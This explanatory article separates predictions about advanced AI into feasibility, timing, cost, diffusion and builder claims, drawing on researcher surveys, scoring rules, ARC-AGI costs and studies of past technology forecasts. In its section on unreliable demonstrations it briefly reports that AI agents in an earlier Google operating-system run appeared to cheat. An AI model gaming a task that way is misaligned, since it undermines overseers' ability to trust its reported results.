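# Splitting Predictions About Advanced AI into Separate Claims: Feasibility, Timing, Cost, Diffusion and Builder

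## What does a prediction about advanced AI claim?

Technology forecasting means predicting which technologies people will invent, when, and how widely they will spread. Forecasts about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do much of the work that now takes skilled people, come from company executives, surveys of researchers, betting markets and professional forecasters. Many are a single sentence, usually a compound claim, which comes true only if several separate things all happen.

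The prediction "By 2030 AI will do the work of a software engineer" contains up to five claims, depending on how the listener interprets it.

- A feasibility claim is a claim that a stated thing is possible at all, which one working demonstration is enough to show. Here: some AI system can take an engineer's tasks from the first request to running code without human help.
- A timing claim is a claim about the date by which something will, or will not, have happened. Here: such a system will exist before the end of 2030.
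- A cost claim is a claim about the price of doing the thing, often compared with paying a person to do it. Here: a year of the system's work will cost less than an engineer's salary.
- A diffusion claim is a claim about how widely the thing will be available, or how many people will adopt it. Here: most software companies will give the system work for which they would otherwise have hired someone.
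- A builder claim is a claim about which company, country or kind of organisation will make it. Here: the system will come from an American company.

The original sentence doesn't mention cost or who would build the AI. The word "will" implies claims about cost and diffusion, because employers rarely replace a worker with a more expensive machine. Listeners usually make their own assumption about the builder.

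### How the claims come apart

Any of the five claims can be right while most of the others are wrong. Suppose that in 2034 a laboratory shows a system that does everything an engineer does but costs several times an engineer's salary, and no customer ever buys it. A forecast could have been right that such a system was feasible but wrong about its date, price and adoption. A forecaster can also name the leading company correctly but misjudge what its product can do. The price of an hour of machine programming can fall as predicted even if the machine still cannot take over a whole job.

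Diffusion can even come before ability, since employers act on what they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put in place.

A timing claim sometimes includes a feasibility claim. The prediction that AI will do an engineer's job by 2030 implies that AI can do the job. But the prediction that no AI will do an engineer's job before 2030 is also a timing claim, and it comes true even if no AI ever does the job.

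Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. That is a claim about feasibility and timing. Small opens the article by saying Amodei believes that engineers "may soon be an extinct species", which is a much stronger claim, about diffusion.

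A month later, Fortune (2026) reported a prediction by the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets AI write software by itself, that the job title could be gone by the end of the year. That is a claim about what employers will do. A year earlier, according to ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?*, Mark Zuckerberg had named both a builder and a date when he predicted that AI would "probably in 2025" be doing the work of mid-level engineers at Meta and other companies.

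The evidence from 2026 supports some of these claims better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor chose to study software engineering because AI's abilities are furthest along there and adoption has been exceptionally rapid, yet they found no AI-driven mass layoffs. New York State asks employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had, for 46 of roughly 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers fill in the form themselves, so it may miss cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI should slow hiring before it leads to dismissals.

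The later figures may reflect slower hiring. US listings for software jobs rose 15% while employment among young developers fell 20%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). For the profession as a whole, *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) found more US developers per head of population in 2025 than in 2021, with average pay of about $148,000. Whether "AI is replacing software engineers" is true depends on which of these measures the speaker means.

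Forecasts written down in advance can also be right on some claims and wrong on others. Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise were about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care, according to the organisers' account in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Older definitions, and a survey that tried to hold the line

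Forecasters drew some of these distinctions long before the present wave of AI. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as the prediction of a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion. Under this definition, a forecaster may predict any one of these without predicting the rest. Invention corresponds to feasibility, and performance makes a feasibility claim more precise by specifying how well the technology must work.

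The committee adapted its definition from one the forecaster Joseph Martino wrote in 1969, adding diffusion because forecasting practice had come to treat its rate as critical. The definition doesn't list cost or builder separately, though price could count as one of a machine's characteristics. The committee did touch on the builder when it noted that governments and companies use forecasting to predict what a competitor will be able to make.

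The claims within a prediction can be hard to keep separate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines doing every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. This definition combines a claim about feasibility ("better") with one about cost ("more cheaply"). The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" excluded a third claim, about diffusion. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047.

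A smaller set of respondents got nearly the same question, with the same instruction, but about occupations instead of tasks. Their 50% date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. This gap is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. One possibility they suggest is that respondents took the question about occupations to be about adoption despite the instruction, in which case the change in wording led them to include diffusion in their forecasts.

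### How forecasters ask and score

Nobody can score a prediction without resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer to a forecast question is yes or no. The prediction "AI will do the work of a software engineer" has none. A version with criteria might be "Before the end of 2030, an AI system will complete without help at least 90 of 100 tasks that a referee draws at random from the past year's work of a named company's engineers."

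Existing benchmarks can measure some predictions about AI. In late 2025, a panel of experts predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and that AI systems outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. Because such a question leaves out price and uptake, the error is easy to interpret as the experts underestimating how soon AI would reach a given level of ability.

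Making a prediction precise enough to check can narrow what it claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines betting markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A market has to settle its bets, so its organisers write criteria that someone can check. These are narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and so easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues conclude that this alone probably leads markets to give earlier dates than surveys.

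A forecaster answers a question with set criteria by giving a probability. For a claim about timing, the forecaster can give either the probability that something happens by a fixed year or the year by which it reaches a fixed probability. The two forms should give consistent answers, but they didn't when Grace and colleagues put one form to half of their respondents and the other to the rest. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

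Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what then happens. When a calibrated forecaster says "70%" on many occasions, they are right about 70% of the time. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. In an early check, Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. Rain came more often when the forecasters gave it higher odds, but it fell only about half the time when they put the probability at 80% or more. Forecasts of AGI cannot be checked this way yet because AGI has not happened, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to them.

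Some questions make sense only if something else happens first. For example, asking how many companies will use an AI engineer in 2032 assumes that one will exist by then. A conditional question states the condition: if an AI engineer exists by the end of 2030, will more than half of large software companies use it two years later? If the condition fails, the question is void and nobody receives a score, so someone who doubts the date can still forecast uptake. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional questions because a separate forecast for each policy helps officials see whether a policy would change the chance of an event. Hearing only that the event has a 20% chance doesn't tell them this.

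The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of yes on the 100-task question scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by shading their forecasts to suit the marking scheme. His score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals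 p. For example, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

Brier's original score added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave figures twice as large as today's version does. His sample of ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

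The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. The same 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 after a yes and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 after a no. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 100%, the log score is infinite. A later section takes up the harder question of whether the scores of several parts add up to a sensible score for the whole prediction.

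The word "decomposition" causes confusion here because forecasting researchers already use it for a way of splitting the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, resolution is a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones (it has nothing to do with resolution criteria), and uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs. Titles such as *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* use the word in Murphy's sense. Murphy's method diagnoses the score of a finished set of forecasts, whereas splitting a prediction into feasibility, timing, cost, diffusion and builder changes the questions before anyone forecasts them.

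### Who needs which claim

The National Research Council committee held that a forecast succeeds if it leads people to make better decisions than they would have made without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary. By that standard, a prediction is worth splitting only if different decisions depend on different parts of it, as they mostly do with AI.

Safety decisions depend chiefly on feasibility. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it is on sale, so they want governments to test systems before release. Policy on jobs and training depends on diffusion, which can lag far behind ability. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues would base labour policy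 on observed effects on jobs and wages, but they warn that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build, so governments have to start before jobs and wages suffer.

Investors need the cost claim. Given the average pay that Lemire reports, a system that does an engineer's work would be a business at $15,000 a year but only a research result at $300,000. Investors also need the builder claim, because they can be right about the technology and still lose money by buying shares in the wrong company. A government worried about a rival state's AI needs the builder claim too. Timing matters to all of them because it determines how long they have to prepare.

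Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on which definition of AGI they were using and how much time they thought they had.

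## What would settle each of the five claims?

Officials and investors who rely on one of the five claims need to know what would settle it. Some claims will be settled on a known date. A feasibility claim could be confirmed at any time, but waiting alone cannot disprove it.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | What the resolution criteria must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: "AI can do X" | One working demonstration | Only a sound argument that X is impossible | What counts as X, how reliably, with how much human help |
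| Timing: "X by the end of 2030" | X happens by then | The date passes without X | The date, and who must have seen X |
| Cost: "X for under $50 by 2030" | Someone does X for less | The date passes and every bill is higher | Price per attempt or per success, and whose price |
| Diffusion: "Half of firms will use X in 2032" | A count finds half or more | A count finds fewer | Which firms, and whether access or regular use counts |
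| Builder: "An American company will make X first" | An American company gets there first | Someone else does | First to show it or first to sell it, and who counts as the maker |

### Why waiting never refutes "it can be done"

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that observation can prove a bare statement of existence but can't refute it. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones proves that they don't, because nobody can search every place and time. "An AI system can do a software engineer's job" has the same form, so fifty years of failed attempts would make it harder to believe but would not refute it.

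One AI that does an engineer's job would refute the claim that no AI ever will. This denial of feasibility has the same form as a physical law. Popper noted that physicists can state the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine", which one working machine would overturn.

In the 1950s John Watkins, a philosopher who followed Popper, drew attention to a type of statement that is harder to settle, which he called all-and-some statements. An example is "for every job there is some machine that could do it". No demonstration can confirm this, because there is always another job to try, and no failure can refute it, because a better machine might still do that job. Many claims about AGI have this form. Forecasters can avoid the problem by using a fixed list, as in the earlier question about 100 tasks drawn at random.

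Adding a date makes it possible to refute the claim as well as confirm it. "Some system will do the job before the end of 2030" fails on 1 January 2031 if no such system exists. But a company could be running one in private, so the criteria have to require public evidence, and the answer then depends partly on what companies choose to show.

Undated feasibility claims would also be a poor basis for scoring forecasters. Events can settle such a claim only by showing it to be true, so if a forecaster said "one day" about everything, every settled prediction would count as a success.

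### Arguments that it can never be done

To deny feasibility, and not just doubt a date, someone has to argue that no machine could ever do what was predicted. Physics sometimes justifies this argument. In *Not even wrong*, Evans compares the Wright brothers' first aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack for one person. Both looked like expensive toys. The plane flew about 200 metres, and the Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds. But the Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel per second, so engineers knew in 1962 that half an hour in the air would require nearly two tonnes of fuel on the pilot's back.

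That argument rules out only one design for personal flight. Evans also mentions Hiram Maxim, who by his own account had solved everything about flight except the engine in the late 19th century. Steam engines were too heavy for the power they produced. This was a sound argument against steam-powered planes, but it didn't apply to planes with internal combustion engines, which came later.

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount is enough.

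The proof by van Rooij and colleagues treats building AI as a learning problem. A learner receives examples of situations, each paired with what a person did, and must produce a program within a set length that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. The researchers then argue that any method able to do this could also solve a second problem, that of deciding whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin flip. Complexity theorists already know that the second problem is intractable, so the learning problem must be too.

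Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The step from one problem to the other works only if the learner can cope with any data that a computer can efficiently generate, including deliberately scrambled data such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is far more regular. A person playing chess, for example, mostly obeys the rules. If one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on ImageNet photographs", a large image-recognition test set, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, but they have done so since 2012.

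Guerzhoy's objection defeats the published proof, which shows only that no single method can learn everything. He doesn't claim that AGI is possible. He says a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and allow for the built-in assumptions that make a learner good at one kind of data. Even then, it would cover only machines that learn from examples of human behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they restate the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the body in its surroundings, which no mathematics can model adequately. Simon (2023), reviewing the 2022 book, calls this step the linchpin.

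The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument rests on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning has guarantees only when future data resemble the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets that condition because it is non-ergodic.

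Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they show AGI to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not logically impossible. Their 2026 paper partly concedes this. It accepts that a computer could simulate a brain if someone had the right equations and starting conditions, but argues that nobody can obtain them. Their position is close to that of the critics of Maxim's steam engine, though they doubt that people could ever devise the missing mathematics. A machine might also do an engineer's job without modelling a brain.

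Landgrebe and Smith make the checkable prediction that machines will fail tests built from constantly renewed material absent from their training. The best evidence so far is against this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 on unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and a version of it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The games have fixed rules and goals, so Landgrebe and Smith could still say that real life is harder.

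### Was the puzzle test "done"?

The games belong to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, offered a grand prize for an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%.

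In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-Pub. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost at $4,560 a puzzle, or $456,000 for the 100 puzzles. The public leaderboard's limit was $10,000. A cheaper setting cost $26 a puzzle and scored 75.7%. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

A question that asked only whether any AI could pass 85% would have resolved yes. Adding the $10,000 limit would have changed the answer to no, and a question about beating the human price would have resolved no at either setting. All three are reasonable readings of "AI can solve ARC".

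Even the cost was unsettled. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens (fragments of words) that o3 processed by the price of a similar product. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate rose from about $3,000 a puzzle to perhaps $30,000. ARC Prize later switched to another product's price, $80 per million tokens, which gives today's figure. Because the estimate changed while the run stayed the same, a question about cost has to specify which price list will be used.

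The cost claim came true quickly. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that by February 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 a puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 96% at $7.17. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at about $12, a 390-fold fall in one year from o3's cost. They caution that much of that fall came from running fewer attempts in parallel, as the expensive o3 run had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%.

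The same problem came back with the newer games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000, but the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say it includes only systems that cost under $10,000 to run. People received roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so $19,000 would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. ARC Prize adds that the electricity equivalent to the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. "Cheaper than a person" could refer to either the payment or the electricity, but the payment is closer to what employers spend, since they pay wages.

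### Unreliable, unreleased and assisted

A system that succeeds once in ten tries satisfies a bare feasibility claim, and for some work that's good enough. If each try costs $900 and a computer can check the result for free, a success costs $9,000 on average. If checking takes an expert a week, or a failure hurts somebody, the same system is close to useless. Brooks uses a stricter standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where a solid demonstration is one that "works again and again".

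A single success is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that works only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first try, and the audience usually doesn't know how many tries came before the success. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google described an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, but didn't say how many retries the project took or whether anyone had restarted the final run by hand. It released neither the code nor the logs.

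Faulty tests and leaked answers can also distort benchmark scores. Landgrebe and Smith describe an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing. In 59.4% of them, the tests or descriptions had serious flaws, and some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, while memorized solutions raise them, so the audit doesn't show whether the benchmark overstated AI ability overall.

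OpenAI also did not release the December o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 OpenAI put on sale four months later was a different model, with less computing power behind each answer. It scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize had run the December test itself, on puzzles it kept private, so the feasibility claim had come true by then, but a claim that customers could use such a system had not. If nobody outside a company has tested its system, even the feasibility claim rests on the company's word.

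Some automated services still rely on people in the background. Waymo's taxis carry no driver, though Brooks disputes whether that makes them driverless. Remote staff respond to queries from the cars, customer agents take calls, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. The number of staff on duty therefore limited what the service could do.

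Criteria can state how much human help is allowed, for example "no person in the car and fewer than one remote intervention per 100 rides". The helpers' wages belong in the cost claim. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless ride services make money.

### Brooks's ladder and his four time scales

Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has published dated predictions since 2018. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, steps and clutter included, he gave three dates:

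- a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026
- an expensive product no earlier than 2030
- an affordable product no earlier than 2035

Brooks separates feasibility, availability and cost for a single robot and gives a date for each. This makes contradictions easier to spot, such as expecting the affordable product before the demonstration. However, he doesn't give prices for "expensive" and "affordable", or forecast how many homes will have the robot or who will make it.

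A "no earlier than" forecast is also hard to get wrong, because only an early arrival can refute it. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036 because of how he worded them. For dexterous robot hands, he gave both an earliest date, 2030, and a latest date, 2040. That forecast would be wrong if the hands arrived too early or too late, so it commits him to much more.

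In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks keeps the stages apart because he thinks people make bad predictions by jumping from one time scale to another, for example by assuming that businesses will change as fast as headlines do. He writes that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid lab demonstrations, and sometimes far longer. Hype can build within months. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

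His software example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991. Within five years all computer science graduate students knew of it, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he saw a talk about one driving on a German motorway, and in 2026 Waymo had permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

A reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI, and suggested they now take ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks answered that people had believed "this time is different" in all of his examples. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about AI. Software doesn't need factories, and the price of solving ARC puzzles with AI fell from hundreds of times the human price to below it in about fourteen months, whereas Brooks allowed five years between expensive robots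 and affordable ones. Software engineers have also adopted AI exceptionally fast (see the previous section).

None of this shows that whole businesses will reorganise quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that companies must still build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. The objection looks strong for price and individual use, but unproven for the economy. The Linux example also shows how much the measured time depends on the chosen endpoint, since it took five years for graduate students to know about Linux and 21 for Microsoft to adopt it.

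### How the claims depend on one another

Cost has the most direct effect on diffusion. At $4,560 a puzzle, only a research laboratory would use o3, while at $1.88 the price hardly matters. Adoption can also lower the price by spreading makers' costs over more customers. Misuse isn't subject to the usual delays because, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

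The builder affects who gets access. OpenAI decided not to sell o3 with as much computing as it had used in December 2024, while an open-source winner of ARC Prize's contest would have made its program available to everyone. The effect of a maker's refusal may not last, though, since rivals were selling higher-scoring systems at a few dollars a puzzle by early 2026.

Builder claims also need care because the first company to build something may not be the one that lasts. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in San Francisco's centre. GM suspended the service in 2023 and ended it a year later, leaving Waymo as the clear leader. A forecaster who had named GM would have been right only about the first builder.

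Feasibility and cost are the hardest pair to separate, because most feasibility claims assume some limit on price and reliability without stating it. Without any limit, the claim is too easy to satisfy. Simple brute-force search had scored up to 50% on the original ARC puzzles years before o3, and a perfect simulation of a brain may be "possible" on a computer that nobody could build. A forecaster can set generous limits for the feasibility question, such as $1 million per attempt and nine successes in ten, and then ask separately when the price will fall below a person's wage.

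## Which parts did past technology forecasts get right?

Researchers can now check thousands of predictions that forecasters made about technology decades ago. Most who have done so gave each prediction a single mark, and none marked all five claims. But some judged claims separately, usually whether the predicted event happened and whether its date was right.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the oldest of these studies, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions of a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions of the technology itself. Effects depend on people using the technology, so this is some evidence that feasibility is easier to forecast than diffusion. Wise was lenient about dates, since he gave credit for predictions that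 had not yet fully come true. He also found that specialists did no better in their own field than anyone else.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds mark the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes their five grades:

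- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": it might still happen
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a prediction as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

These grades partly separate timing from feasibility. "Not Yet" means the date was wrong but the idea may have been right, while "Oops" means the idea itself was wrong. Averaging the judges' grades loses this distinction. If four judges mark a prediction "Okay" and four mark it "Oops", the average is 3, the grade for "Not Yet", which none of them gave. The judges differed greatly over how many of the predictions had come true, so we can't use the 45% to work out how often Kahn and Wiener were right about the idea and wrong only about the date.

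Albright also sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to computing's steady record, by 1967, of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Because forecasters could predict cost, they could also predict feasibility and diffusion more easily.

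Many items on the list combined more than one claim. One of the four worst-rated was "Inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based BMD" (ballistic missile defence). The US Army briefly ran such a defence in the 1970s, but it was neither cheap nor very effective, so a judge could mark the prediction wrong for either reason.

Another of the worst-rated items was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, among other purposes. This was feasible before Kahn and Wiener made their forecast. An American test in 1962 dug a crater about 100 metres deep, and the Soviet Union later set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for industrial purposes. But the practice never became common, and both countries gave it up. The low rating makes sense if the item is read as a claim about diffusion rather than feasibility.

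Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Muehlhauser infers from this that they expected about that share to come true, since they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. If they had put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who said 50% every time would have had a better score of 0.25.

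### Did it happen, and did it happen on time?

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked whether each predicted event had happened and when. They counted a forecast as successful if the error in timing was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the study's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

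Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will eventually happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If they are right, that is a good reason to ask about feasibility and timing separately, since different people or methods should answer each question.

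Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger study for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. The study again found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and that short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. New Space Economy suggests that forecast users should separate technical feasibility, prototype demonstration, operational deployment, commercial adoption and economic effect. This list divides diffusion more finely than the five claims do, but leaves out price and builder.

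Mullins (2018) assessed forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study requested by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She took the forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, which covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. For each forecast she recorded whether the event had happened and, separately, whether it had happened near the predicted date. She uses flying cars to show how wording can change the result. The forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because inventors had built some, but the forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

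Her tables cover 423 forecasts. Summed across methods, 236 of the predicted events (56%) happened at some point, and 152 (36%) happened close enough to the predicted date. So 84 came at the wrong time and 187 never happened. Those 187 make up more than two thirds of the failures in this collection, contrary to the common claim that forecasters see what is coming and only miss the date. However, fewer than a third of the forecasts were about technology, and a population figure that a country never reached is a different kind of failure from a machine that nobody managed to build.

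These results also conflict with the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, but the comparison isn't fair. The predicted event happened for 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%), compared with 52 of the 78 that extended numerical trends (67%). Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and the two methods were applied to different questions. The United Nations used numerical trends to forecast the growth of cities, which changes slowly. RAND's experts made predictions such as a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, which is hard to score as right or wrong because soldiers had been firing bazookas since 1942.

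The length of the forecast made little difference in this study. About 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those more than 20 years ahead. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The success rate for long forecasts was far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, although both studies used the 30% rule. This is probably partly because Open Philanthropy chose the reports in part for their analytical rigour.

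Fye and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. But an error in years can be measured only for events that have happened. This excludes technologies that still don't exist after their predicted dates, which will be late if they come at all. Leaving them out makes the forecasters look less over-optimistic about dates than they were.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Failing to show this isn't evidence that the method was better. The other methods with more than a handful of forecasts succeeded 31% to 49% of the time, so they probably did beat 21%. But Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find the random-guess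 model convincing (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). It is very hard to say how often a guess would succeed when some forecasts are much easier than others.

### Counting working systems but not their use

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, took the opposite approach to dates and were explicit about leaving out diffusion. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, from sources that included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists then judged them. A prediction was entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had done at least one of the following:

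- built a complete system and qualified it through tests
- offered the system for sale
- put the system into use, even experimentally

The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed scored 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The scores ignored how many armies had bought each weapon, because armies often wait for a war before buying. Kott and Perconti found readiness easier and more objective to judge than adoption, and recommend it as the main measure of success. They also argue for forecasting politics and technology separately.

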